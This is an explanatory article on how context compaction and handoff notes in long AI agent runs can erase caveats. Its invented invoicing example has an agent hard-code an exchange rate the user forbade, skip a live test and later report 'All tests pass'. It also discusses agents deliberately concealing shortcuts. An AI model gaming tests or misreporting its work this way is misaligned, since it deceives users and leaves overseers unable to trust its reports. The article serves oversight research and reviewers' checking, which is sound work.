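# How context summaries and handoff notes can hide earlier shortcuts in long AI agent runs

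## How agents keep working after their context fills up

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading the results until it produces a final answer. A single run can last for hours and generate far more text than the model can take in at once. Developers therefore have the agent, or another model, summarize the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary. If the agent skipped or faked earlier work, the summary may be the only place where the continuing agent, or a person who reviews the work later, could learn of it.

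### Why a long run overflows

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used to train the model. The window holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, every tool result, and the reply the model is writing, including its private reasoning. Anthropic's recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and its older ones 200,000. A request that exceeds the window produces an error, and a reply that reaches the limit is cut off.

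An agent's context fills up because each tool call makes the next prompt longer. The software around the model, called the harness, runs its tool calls, manages its context and controls when it stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either answers or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

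If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps. By then the harness has sent about 10 million tokens in total, because it resends the earlier text at every step. Providers discount text that they have recently processed, but that text takes up just as much of the window. Most of the text comes from tool outputs. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, cites a measurement in which tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn of one software-engineering agent. The survey cautions that this is one study of one harness.

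### Why developers compact

Compaction means replacing the agent's accumulated history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the run can continue. Compaction also helps because long prompts make agents slower and less accurate. The same survey reports that responses from the coding agent OpenHands took 16 seconds on average by the hundredth step when nothing shortened the history. It also describes a test of 18 leading models by the company Chroma, in which every model did worse as its input grew, in some cases well before the window was full.

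OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large gain from combining compaction with retained reasoning. The benchmark is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score rose to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. The gain reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much compaction contributed by itself. The score also measures how efficiently the model played, and a summary can be good enough to win a game while leaving out things a reviewer would want to know.

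Compaction also makes long runs possible. OpenAI advertises it to developers using its GPT-5.3-Codex model as the feature that allows "multi-hour reasoning" without hitting the context limit.

### Compaction step by step

The harness or the provider's server counts the tokens in use and starts compaction when they pass a threshold. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets the default threshold at 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on a company's in-house system, reports a threshold of 80%. Anthropic's *Compaction*, which covers the version that runs on the company's servers, gives a fixed default of 150,000 tokens. On a model with a window of one million tokens, that default starts compaction while 85% of the window is still empty, so a large window does not guarantee that a run will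 avoid compaction.

Next, the compactor, which is the model that writes the shorter version, receives the history and a prompt. Usually the compactor is the agent's own model. Developers can substitute a cheaper one, and an example in the Inspect manual gives the job to GPT-5 mini. The prompt matters a good deal, since it tells the compactor what counts as worth keeping. Anthropic's server-side default is short: it asks for anything helpful, and mentions the state of the work, next steps and learnings. Anthropic's *Context editing* prints a longer default, which the company ships in its software kit for developers. That prompt asks for a summary under five headings:

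1. the task, with the user's success criteria and constraints;
2. the current state, beginning with "What has been completed so far";
3. discoveries, including decisions, errors and approaches that failed;
4. next steps, with blockers and open questions;
5. other context to preserve, such as the user's preferences and any promises made to the user.

Neither prompt includes an instruction to identify completed items that the agent never tested, or that it completed in a different way from the one the user asked for. The prompts allow a careful compactor to record this under open questions or decisions, but don't require it. Developers can also write their own prompt, which on Anthropic's servers replaces the default entirely. The company's sample custom prompt tells the compactor to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, and doesn't mention the status of the work.

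The harness then rebuilds the model's input, and systems differ in what they keep word for word. Inspect keeps the system messages and the input messages that set the task, and replaces the rest of the conversation with the summary. Anthropic's software kit replaces the whole message history, so the user's original request remains only as the compactor's paraphrase. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) lists the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved memory among the things that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads from disk. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the files it worked on most recently. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns verbatim and summarizes only the earlier ones.

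In Anthropic's example for the software kit, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens becomes a summary of two or three thousand. The summary includes the claims that the agent has analyzed 52 files and that test coverage is 67%. The outputs behind those claims are no longer in the model's input, so the continuing agent can either trust the claims or redo the work. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details among the poor uses of this summarization feature.

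If the run goes on long enough, the context window fills again. Inspect's summary method then works only from the existing summary onward. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, loads the previous summary, the messages it retained and whatever followed, and leaves the older history unread on disk. In both cases, the second compactor receives only the first compactor's summary of the run's early events. Anything the first summary left out stays out unless the agent comes across it again in a file or saved log.

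### Trimming, clearing, notes and fresh starts

Summarizing is one method among several, and they lose different things. Inspect offers five settings:

| Setting | What happens to the history | What the model still receives verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A model condenses it into one message | System and input messages |
| Edit | The harness removes old reasoning, then old tool results | The agent's messages and tool calls, plus the three latest tool results |
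| Trim | The harness drops the oldest messages | System and input messages, plus 80% of the conversation |
| Native | The model provider's own service compresses it | Depends on the provider |
| Auto | Native where the provider offers it, otherwise Summary | As for the method that runs |

Trimming, the crudest method, removes early messages whole, without a model rewriting anything. *Building an internal agent* describes a first version that discarded old tool responses whenever space ran out, and reports that this worked poorly. Clearing tool results, which Inspect calls editing, keeps the agent's own statements, such as "the tests pass", but replaces the test output that would confirm or contradict them with a placeholder. OpenAI's native compaction returns an encrypted item that the company describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable". The agent can continue from it, but a person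 cannot read its contents.

Agents can also save information before a compaction. Inspect and Anthropic both offer a memory tool, which lets the agent write and read files in a folder. As the context nears the compaction threshold, the harness warns the agent to save what matters. Inspect's documentation suggests saving decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps. A memory file that an agent writes in one session for use in the next is a handoff note, as is a progress log or a list of finished features.

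Two other arrangements create the same gap without a window filling up. An agent may pass part of the work to a sub-agent, a second copy of a model with its own context window. In Claude Code, only the sub-agent's summary and a little metadata come back, so the main agent never receives the files the sub-agent read or the commands it ran. The harness may also start a fresh instance, a new copy of the model that lacks the earlier history and has only what it is given or can look up. Anthropic allows for this in its longer prompt by telling the compactor that the summary's reader may be "another instance of yourself". A boundary is any point at which history is compacted or work passes to a fresh instance.

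### What lies outside the context

A context boundary changes the model's input but does not change the agent's files. Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, which is still there after a compaction. Code, files, saved test results and version history make up the environment state, which any later instance with access can inspect.

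Some information exists only in the context until somebody writes it down. Suppose an agent tries one software library, finds that it corrupts dates before 1970, and switches to another. The code shows which library the agent chose, but the reason is only in a tool result and a few lines of reasoning. If the summary omits it, a fresh instance may well switch back. Instructions the user typed during the conversation can be lost in the same way, and so can the knowledge of which checks the agent ran and which it meant to run later.

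A handoff note persists like any other file, but it is a model's account of the work and can be wrong or incomplete in the same ways as a summary. A fresh instance that opens a progress log is reading an earlier session's description of the code, and has to run the code to find out whether that description is accurate.

The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, messages, actions and the results it received. This record can survive compaction. Inspect keeps every message and changes only the model's input, and OpenClaw leaves the whole conversation on disk. Even when the record is kept, the agent may not have access to it. *Building an internal agent* describes a harness that gives the agent its old context as a searchable file after each compaction, so the agent can recover a lost detail if something in the summary prompts it to search.

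### Shortcuts, workarounds and caveats

A shortcut is a step that makes work look finished or pass a check without doing what the user asked. For example, a user might ask an agent to add currency conversion with live exchange rates to an invoicing program. The agent might read the test, find that it expects 100 dollars to become 92 euros, and write a function that always multiplies by 0.92. The test would pass, but the program would have no live rates.

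A workaround is legitimate if, for example, the rate service refuses connections from the agent's machine, the user agrees to use a saved file of rates for now, and the agent tells the user that it has built on that file. Using the same file becomes a shortcut if the agent adds it without telling the user and reports that live conversion works.

A caveat is a statement in the record that some part of the work is incomplete, unverified or done with a workaround. In this case it could be a single line, such as "rates come from a saved file; live service not connected". It might appear in a code comment, in a message to the user, or only in the agent's private reasoning.

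When the context window fills, the saved file is still on disk, and an instance that opened the conversion code could find out where the rates come from. Whether it has a reason to look depends on the summary or note it is given. "Currency conversion added, tests pass" is true of the hard-coded function, the permitted workaround and a finished feature, so the summary or note has to include the caveat to distinguish them. The caveat can be missing because the agent never wrote one, or because the compactor dropped it or reworded it into a plain claim of completion. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell which happened and has to check the record from before the summary was written.

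## The argument that a summary can turn a shortcut into completed work

An agent can take a shortcut on the first day of a long run, mention it honestly at the time, and still end the run with a record in which the shortcut looks like finished work. The argument that boundaries cause this has six steps:

1. Agents sometimes take shortcuts.
2. At a boundary, the compactor leaves out the caveat or rewords it.
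3. The continuing agent treats the summary as true.
4. Later work builds on the shortcut.
5. The reviewer reads the last summary or the final report, and does not go back to the earlier history.
6. Each further boundary gives the caveat another chance to disappear.

A shortcut can stay hidden even if nothing builds on it and the run has only one summary or handoff. Later work that builds on the shortcut makes it harder to fix, and each additional summary or handoff makes it more likely that the record of the shortcut is lost.

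### A fixed exchange rate over three days

In an invented example, again using the invoicing program, the user writes: "Show invoice totals in euros, using live rates from the rate service. Don't use fixed rates." On day one the agent calls the service, which rejects the call because the agent has no access key. The agent then writes a function, `get_rate()`, that always returns 0.92. The test that expects 92 euros for 100 dollars passes. The agent switches off a second test, which contacts the live service.

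| Point in the run | Exact wording | What a reader can no longer learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Note, end of day one | "get_rate() returns a fixed 0.92 because the rate service needs a key. Unit test passes; live-rate test skipped. TODO: get key, connect service." | That the user ruled out fixed rates |
| Summary, during day two | "Currency conversion works (rates.py). Unit test passes, live-rate test skipped. TODO: key." | That the rate is fixed |
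| Note, end of day two | "Currency conversion done, tests pass. Next: monthly revenue report in euros." | That a test was skipped and a key is missing |
| Final report, day three | "Invoices and the monthly revenue report now show euro totals. All tests pass." | That conversion was ever unfinished |

Each change is small, and most of the sentences are defensible. Conversion works on the example in the test, and every test that ran passed.

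The day-three agent is a new instance with the closing note from day two and the project's files. It cannot know from the note alone that the rate is fixed. If it opens `rates.py`, it will see the constant, and if it runs the tests, it will see one listed as skipped. It won't learn from either that the user ruled out fixed rates, because the user said so in the conversation and no note recorded it. The agent could reasonably take 0.92 for an agreed placeholder. It also has no record of the rejected call, which appeared only in a tool result on day one.

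Suppose the agent writes the revenue report without checking the code behind `get_rate()`. It calls the function and adds a test whose expected total it copies from the program's output. Two passing tests now depend on 0.92, and both will fail when somebody connects the live service. If the real rate moves to 0.86 before then, an invoice for 10,000 dollars will show 9,200 euros instead of 8,600.

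A reviewer who has only the final report knows less than the agent working on day three did. A reviewer with the code can find the constant, although nothing in the report suggests opening the file that contains it. Comparing the first note with the third would reveal the change at once, but if each session overwrites the same file, the first note exists only in version history. The full trajectory contains the rejected call, the agent's reasoning and the user's original sentence.

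### Four ways to lose a caveat

In the example the caveat disappears by several routes, and a reviewer would need a different check for each.

The compactor can omit the caveat. "TODO: key" is in the second day's summary but missing from the next note, with nothing to mark the omission. According to *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), one of the standing faults of summaries is that nobody can detect their errors from the compacted text alone.

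A model that compacts an agent's history into a summary can change the status of a task, for example from "live-rate test skipped" to "tests pass". *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests models as compactors, calls the general form "premature commitment": the summary states as settled something that the history left unresolved. In one case, a research agent looking for a school with a Latin name had just found Emmanuel College, which matched two clues and contradicted two others, since "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. Twelve models then compacted the same history. One headed its summary "Answer Identified", while another noted that the name was Hebrew and needed checking. The agent that continued from "Answer Identified" submitted a wrong answer two actions later. Several agents whose summaries kept the doubt also settled on a wrong school, though a different one.

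Chen and colleagues do not count it as an error when a compactor faithfully copies a belief that the agent never checked. By that standard, if the day-one agent had written "tests pass" in its own messages, a compactor that repeated the phrase would have made no error, but the caveat would still be missing.

The summary can also omit the rule that made the step a shortcut. A reader who opens the code then sees the constant but has no reason to object to it. Whether the rule is lost depends on whether the harness keeps the user's messages word for word. Even when it does, the agent may follow the summary instead. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) traced 15 failed runs to summary entries that changed the meaning of the task, although the agent still had the original instruction in its context.

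Finally, the evidence for a claim can be deleted while the claim remains. Semenov and Dorofeev propose replacing summaries with a fixed deletion rule that removes the most recoverable material first. The rule starts with stretches of work in which the agent changed something, and strips shell commands and their outputs before removing a stretch entirely. They reason that the changes persist in the environment. An edited file does persist, but the record of the rejected call to the rate service is lost unless somebody saved the log. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a harness for a small coding model that can delete evidence before the compactor reads it. If the history is too long for the summarization request, the harness deletes the oldest complete turns until it fits, so a caveat in those turns never reaches the compactor.

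Running the tests again would expose a reworded status, but the reviewer has to go back to the user's original request to find a lost rule.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument requires only an occasional shortcut, and an agent has many chances to take one in a run that lasts for days. Shortcuts may still be too rare for this to matter much, in which case the sensible response is better tests and training, and the wording of summaries is a side issue. The argument also requires the agent to have admitted the shortcut, so that there was a caveat for the compactor to drop. If an agent never admits its shortcuts, the summary is not what hides them. Whether agents admit them is a question for studies of agents' reports on their own work.

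A compactor doesn't have to drop caveats either, since a caveat takes only a line and a harness can store it separately. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) splits an agent's memory into confirmed facts, claims pending verification, and a history of superseded or rejected claims. "Live rates connected" could stay among the pending claims until a test confirmed it. This is a good reason to doubt that loss is inevitable, but in current practice a compactor usually writes free text under a few headings. Separate storage also helps only if the model files the claim correctly. If an agent records "conversion works" as a confirmed fact, the caveat is still lost.

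The continuing agent might check the summary by running the tests before building on it, and some developers encourage such caution. Min and Chen quote the agent Hermes, whose harness puts a notice before every summary telling the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". But the agent still has to know which line to check. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* describes summaries as a mixture of facts from tool outputs and inferences by the compactor, which the agent cannot tell apart afterwards. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests the same problem by giving an agent inherited one-line memories, each linked to a source record, and a limited number of lookups. Each memory reads the same whether or not a later record has withdrawn it, so the agent cannot tell from the wording which ones to look up. The wording of "Currency conversion done" likewise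 does not show whether the line needs checking.

Agents may also fail to check earlier notes even when they can easily do so. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave a coding agent a store of four notes relevant to its task, with tools and instructions for reading them, but the agent never consulted it in 114 turns. This was a single run of one model.

Later work sometimes exposes a shortcut, but only if it uses the faulty part differently from the original test. If the revenue report also covered British customers, for example, `get_rate()` would return 0.92 for pounds as well, and somebody might notice that the totals were wrong.

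Reviewers can often look past the last summary to the original history. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent, warns that compaction errors are silent, that they compound, and that nobody can recover from them "once the original history is gone", but harnesses such as OpenClaw's keep the full record on disk. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that condensing an 800,000-token record into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 costs 13 dollars, and that writing the summary alone takes about 26 minutes. Nobody would pay that at every step, but it is cheap for one review at the end of an important project. This step of the argument therefore depends more on whether reviewers usually check the record than on whether they can.

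### Innocent loss and deliberate concealment

In the example, the day-one agent wrote an honest note, and two later rewrites unintentionally removed its account of the shortcut. An agent could also hide the shortcut on purpose by writing "Currency conversion done, tests pass" on day one, so that the task would count as complete. Developers can address accidental loss with a better summary prompt, but that does little about an agent that misreports its work.

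The reviewer has the same sentence in the same file in both cases. Reading it more carefully does not help, because a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on audit records, cites this result from Zhao and colleagues, who also distinguish a log's integrity from its completeness. An intact version history of the progress file can show that nobody altered the notes afterwards, but not that the notes mentioned everything.

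To learn more, the reviewer needs material that neither the agent nor the compactor wrote, such as tool outputs that the harness captured automatically. Those outputs would show that the service rejected the call on day one. The day-one note, if it survives, would show that the agent disclosed the problem and that the disclosure was lost later.

Comparing summaries across many runs might help distinguish accidental loss from concealment. Accidental loss should remove some details that make the agent look good along with some that make it look bad, whereas concealment should remove mainly the unfavorable ones. Even this test is weak, because a prompt to report what the agent has completed may bias a summary towards successes without any intent to conceal.

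### How much survives many boundaries

The last step of the argument is that a caveat becomes less likely to survive as the number of boundaries grows. Suppose a caveat survives each boundary with probability *s*, independently of the earlier ones. It then survives *k* boundaries with probability *s*^*k*. If *s* were 0.9, a value chosen for illustration and not measured, a caveat from the start of the run would have a 59% chance of surviving 5 boundaries and a 12% chance of surviving 20.

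Most shortcuts would not date from the very start. A run with *k* boundaries has *k* + 1 stretches of work between them. A shortcut in the first stretch has to cross all *k* boundaries, and one in the last stretch crosses none. If shortcuts are spread evenly over the stretches, and the agent flags each one when it takes it, the share still flagged at the end is the average of 1, *s*, *s*², and so on up to *s*^*k*:

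(1 − *s*^(*k*+1)) / ((*k* + 1)(1 − *s*))

By this calculation, with *s* = 0.9, the share still flagged is 78% for 5 boundaries and 42% for 20. Raising *s* to 0.99 increases the share for 20 boundaries to 91%.

The 0.9 is not an estimate. Chen and colleagues judged that compactors that cut the history to a tenth of its length preserved 69% of the items needed to continue a task, but those items include ordinary facts and goals as well as unresolved doubts.

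The assumption of independence is also doubtful, for two reasons that both make a caveat more likely to last. A caveat placed prominently in one summary, such as in a list of open problems, may be copied into every later one. An agent may also rediscover the shortcut by reading the code and flag it again. Both effects can be quantified, and each row below assumes the same 90% chance that a caveat survives a single boundary.

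| Assumption | Caveats from the start of the run still flagged after 20 boundaries |
|---|---|
| Every caveat survives each boundary with probability 0.9 | 12% |
| Half the caveats always survive; the other half survive each boundary with probability 0.8 | 51% |
| Survival is 0.9, and a missing caveat returns at each boundary with probability 0.05 | 36% |

So even if an experiment with one boundary measured 90% survival exactly, survival after twenty boundaries could still be anywhere in this range, or outside it.

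The available evidence suggests losses are not independent from one summary to the next. Min and Chen tracked decisions and to-do items that had no source in any tool output or earlier summary. Of these, 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were present three summaries later. If each entry had an independent 20.5% chance of surviving each new summary, fewer than 1% would have lasted that long. So some entries seem much more likely to last than others, or else the compactor produced the same entry again. These entries are the compactor's own inferences, so they are only a rough guide to what happens to caveats.

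Saha's experiment shows that a summary can lose many facts together. He gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a file of ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code, then deleted the file and forced 108 compactions. All ten facts were missing from the first summary. If each fact had a 90% chance of surviving independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. They were absent from 106 of the 108 summaries. The facts were unrelated to the agent's work, so there was little reason to keep them, and a caveat about the current task might be more likely to survive. Towards the end, the agent was searching the harness's session files on disk to reconstruct the facts. Lost information can therefore be recovered if a copy exists and the agent realizes something is missing.

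### What a formal theory can and cannot settle

Tirmazi and colleagues come closest to a mathematical treatment. They compare compaction to a problem in communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to answer a question. Alice holds the whole history and sends Bob a single message. Bob also receives a question, which he must answer from the message alone. Their main theorem is that the shortest summary from which a given set of questions can be answered within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same.

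In this model, as in the reviewer's case, the compactor finishes the summary before anyone asks a question. If a reviewer later asks whether the invoices use live rates, the compactor may have left that detail out as unimportant.

The theory also suggests that lack of room is a poor reason to drop caveats. *Context Compaction Theory* draws on a known result about summaries used to check whether an item belongs to a recorded set. For *N* items and a false-positive rate of ε, such a summary needs at least *N* log₂(1/ε) bits. Tirmazi and colleagues don't apply this to shortcuts, but for ten shortcuts and a 1% false-positive rate it comes to about 66 bits, or roughly eight bytes. Ordinary sentences take far more space than an ideal code, yet ten one-line caveats would still fill only a few hundred tokens. A summary that had to answer every possible question about the history could need much more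 space. For one family of questions, about which software packages a project depends on, Tirmazi and colleagues show that the summary must be at least as long as the full list, to within a constant factor.

A real compactor can fall far short of the bound. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. After compaction the model was wrong on 51% to 56% of questions, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it kept the full list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure designed for such questions, would have been wrong on about a third. Thousands of arbitrary strings are much harder to condense than a few caveats. In all three runs, though, the compactor included a caveat in the summary that it could not store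 the list and would answer many questions wrongly.

The theory does not support the formula *s*^*k* because it covers only a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem, noting only that if one compaction cannot preserve an answer, a series of them cannot either.

### Why a fresh instance might catch the shortcut

A boundary can also help. The instance that wrote `return 0.92` had its reasons in context and may keep accepting them. A fresh instance has no stake in the earlier work and sees the code without those reasons. People rely on the same effect when they ask a colleague to check their work.

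One of Chen and colleagues' cases shows how a second look can help. A research agent had searched for 145 rounds and produced about 700,000 characters of history, mostly search results. Two of those results pointed to the answer, but the agent had opened neither. When GPT-5.6 Sol compacted the history, it picked out both and marked the conclusion as needing confirmation. The continuing agent confirmed it in three actions, while the original agent, carrying on without compaction, had needed 49. The other eleven compactors did not identify the crucial article. This case involves an overlooked lead, and the benchmark uses only tasks that the agent had solved every time before compaction, so it does not test whether a newcomer would catch faked work.

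Whether a fresh instance catches the shortcut depends largely on what it receives and what it is asked to do. If the day-three agent receives the user's original request and the repository, and is asked to check each requirement, it has both "Don't use fixed rates" and `return 0.92` in front of it. If it instead receives the note that ends "Next: monthly revenue report in euros", it has no reason to open `rates.py`. Reading the summary first therefore removes part of the advantage of using a fresh instance.

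A fair comparison is the same agent in a run that never reached a boundary. That agent would still have its day-one reasoning and the rejected call in its context, and it might mention the fixed rate in its final report. If it would have done so, the boundary caused the omission. If it would have written "All tests pass" anyway, the boundary hid nothing from the user, and a fresh instance reading the code was more likely to find the problem.

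## Experiments that compact the history and let the agent resume

In CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues stopped an agent partway through each of 200 tasks, replaced its history with a summary from one of twelve compactors, and checked whether it still finished. On tasks that the agent had solved in every attempt before compaction, it finished 56.7% of the time on average after compaction. Many of the summaries behind the failures had changed the status of the work, for example by recording a guess as a finding. The results can't show whether summaries hide shortcuts, because Chen and colleagues started only from successful runs and did not look for shortcuts in them. Other experiments are more relevant to that question, but none appears to test it directly.

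### How CompAct-Bench works

The benchmark has 79 research questions that require web searches, 96 bug fixes in software projects, and 25 workspace tasks that involve files and other tools. The agent that attempts the tasks, called the executor, runs on Claude Opus 4.8 for research and coding and on GPT-5.5 Codex for workspace tasks. Chen and colleagues kept only the tasks that the executor solved in all three of its attempts, so that a failure after compaction would be unlikely to mean that the task was too hard.

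For each task, they then:

1. took one successful run and cut it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through;
2. gave the history before the cut to a compactor and asked for a summary a tenth as long, with up to 30 requests to get the length right;
3. restored the files to their state at the cut, and gave the executor the original task and the summary;
4. let the executor continue for at most as many actions as the successful run had taken after the cut.

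If the successful run took 40 actions and the cut came after 10, the resumed executor was allowed 30 more. It resumed three times from each summary, and the score is the share of those attempts that succeeded. The task, files, executor and action limit were the same for all twelve compactors, so apart from chance, differences in score come from the summaries.

### How often the executor finished

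Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries. The executor succeeded 68.5% of the time using them (95% confidence interval 62.0% to 74.5%). Gemini 3.8 Flash came next at 65.5%, and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro came last at 46.0%.

The other 43.3% of summaries did not necessarily mislead the executor. In each of the three domains, the executor ran out of actions in more than nine in ten failures. Chen and colleagues think it often spent those actions finding or checking things again. They did not run the executor with its full history under the same action limit. Compaction probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 56.7% and 100%, because an agent that succeeds three times may fail on the fourth, and a run that takes a few more actions than the original counts as a failure.

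The timing of the cut had opposite effects on research and coding. Success on research questions fell from 52.9% with an early cut to 42.6% at the midpoint and 34.6% with a late one. Success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 72.7% and then 86.1%. Workspace tasks went best with a cut at the midpoint, though there were only eight or nine of them at each cut.

In every domain, the compactor had more history to condense at the later cuts, so length alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent's edits are in the repository, the folder of project files. A research agent's candidates, rejected answers and doubts exist only in its context, so the summary has to include all of them.

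### Resuming from the code with no history

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues restarted the executor on the coding tasks with the original instructions but no history or summary. They rebuilt the repository by replaying the agent's commands and edits up to the cut in a fresh copy. For comparison, they started the executor from the untouched repository with the same action limit.

| What the executor received besides the task | Success, cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
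|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched repository | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Repository as it stood at the cut | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Repository as it stood at the cut, plus a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

After a late cut, the executor completed 71.9% of the tasks with no account of the earlier agent's work. A summary added about 14 percentage points at the two later cuts and nothing at the earliest. On research questions, where the executor had no files to inherit, the success rates without a summary were 26.9%, 15.4% and 7.4%, and a summary added 26 or 27 points at each cut.

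This suggests how a shortcut could stay in the code after its explanation is lost, as `return 0.92` would in the invoicing example. CompAct-Bench supports the general point that an agent can finish work from code whose history it doesn't know, although every repository came from a run that later succeeded.

Among the coding runs that succeeded after a late cut, 41% finished within two actions, which leaves little room for checking inherited code. This did no harm here because the inherited code was sound, but an executor that inherited the fixed exchange rate and did the same would submit it as finished.

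### What was wrong with the summaries

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol annotate the failures in three stages. It first used the original history to list what an agent would need to know at the cut, about 28 items per task. It then compared each summary with the list, without seeing how the resumed run went. Last, it described the executor's behavior without seeing the summary. People reviewed some of the annotations, but Chen and colleagues report no figure for how often the reviewers agreed with the model.

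Compactors left out 25.3% of the listed items and distorted 5.6%. The annotator marked six types of error, and one summary could contain several. The table gives the share of failed runs whose summary contained each type. An early failure is a run that ended without success while actions remained, for example by submitting a wrong answer.

| Error | What the annotator looked for | Early failures | Runs that used up their actions |
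|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact or piece of evidence is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | A guess that the history left open appears as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | A question the agent had settled is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Progress or state loss | Finished work, pending work or test status is wrong | 55.2% | 44.6% |
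| Constraint or goal distortion | A requirement has changed or disappeared | 25.4% | 24.3% |

The summary "Currency conversion done, tests pass" would probably count as progress or state loss, because the history contains a skipped test. The annotator did not count a missing requirement as an error if the executor still had it in the original task. Every executor had the original task word for word, so the benchmark provides little evidence about harnesses that replace the user's request with a paraphrase.

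Premature commitment and state loss were both about 10 points more common in early failures. This fits the idea that an agent stops too soon when its summary overstates its progress, but the evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of early failures, but all the percentages are consistent with 67. With so few cases, a gap as large as the one for premature commitment would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Several of those cases also come from the same task with different compactors, which weakens the evidence further.

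The annotator also recorded "unverified commitment", where the executor acted on an unresolved guess as if it were established, in 45.9% of the failed runs. The rate was 10.5 points higher when the summary had distorted a constraint or goal, 7.3 points higher when it had distorted a fact, and only 5.2 points higher when it had presented a guess as settled, although that last error should lead to unverified commitment most directly. These are associations among failed runs, and a confusing task could produce both a poor summary and a careless continuation.

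In 9.8% of failed runs, the executor skipped unfinished work, a category that includes claiming a pending item was complete. In 95.1% of failed runs, it tried to recover missing information, so these agents did not simply trust what they were given. But a false claim of completion leaves no visible gap that would prompt them to search.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back from the failed check to the action responsible. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Two independent rounds of annotation agreed on every run. This shows that agents act on what summaries contain, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the entry.

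### How a guess became a requirement

The search for a school with a Latin name, in which one compactor headed its summary "Answer Identified", also contains a case of state distortion, a compaction error that changes the status of something in the history. The question described the 1990s merger of a girls' school and a boys' school in a town whose history went back to the late nineteenth century, but it didn't mention gold. In its second round of searching, the executor added "gold rush town" to a query, presumably as a guess about the kind of town, and repeated the phrase in six later rounds.

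All twelve compactors treated the gold rush as part of the task, although it came from the agent's own query. Some of the resumed agents then objected to Emmanuel College because its town was not a gold-rush town. Several moved on to Columba Catholic College, which has a Latin name and is in a gold-rush town but was formed by merging three schools. In its second action, one agent rejected Columba because of the merger, but 20 actions later it submitted Columba's former girls' school.

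The school was Veritas College in Springs, a South African mining town. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and in one of those cases the agent had found a web page that reproduced the benchmark question. All the agents had the original question in their context and could have seen that it did not mention gold.

In another research task, the wording of a caveat seems to have mattered more than its presence. The executor had found an article that matched a rare clue but had eight authors instead of the required seven, so it decided to look elsewhere. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch. Three also recorded that the article was ruled out, and a fourth listed the mismatch without suggesting another look at the article. All four led to the right answer. The other eight left the article open as a candidate, and five of them led the executor to use all 39 of its remaining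 actions.

An accurate summary may not be enough either. In one task, agents had to identify which of three physical therapists had presented at a conference in a particular year. All twelve summaries of the work so far were accurate, but agents continuing from eleven of them submitted a wrong name, typically with more than 80 actions unused. Some had relied on spam pages that they had already recognized as unreliable. In the original run, the executor had looked for an independent record and found the list of presenters. Chen and colleagues conclude that the summaries did not pass on the practice of testing an answer before submitting it, which the history had never stated as a rule.

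*Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, compares agents given only the repository with agents that also received notes or the raw record of the earlier run. In one bug fix, only the agent with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the relevant test and recorded uncertainty about the earlier agent's partial fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether anyone had validated the fix, and the agent that received them failed, while agents with the raw record or a free-form summary succeeded. These are hand-picked cases, but they show that an agent's success can depend on how clearly its notes state what has and hasn't been tested.

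### Longer runs and repeated compaction

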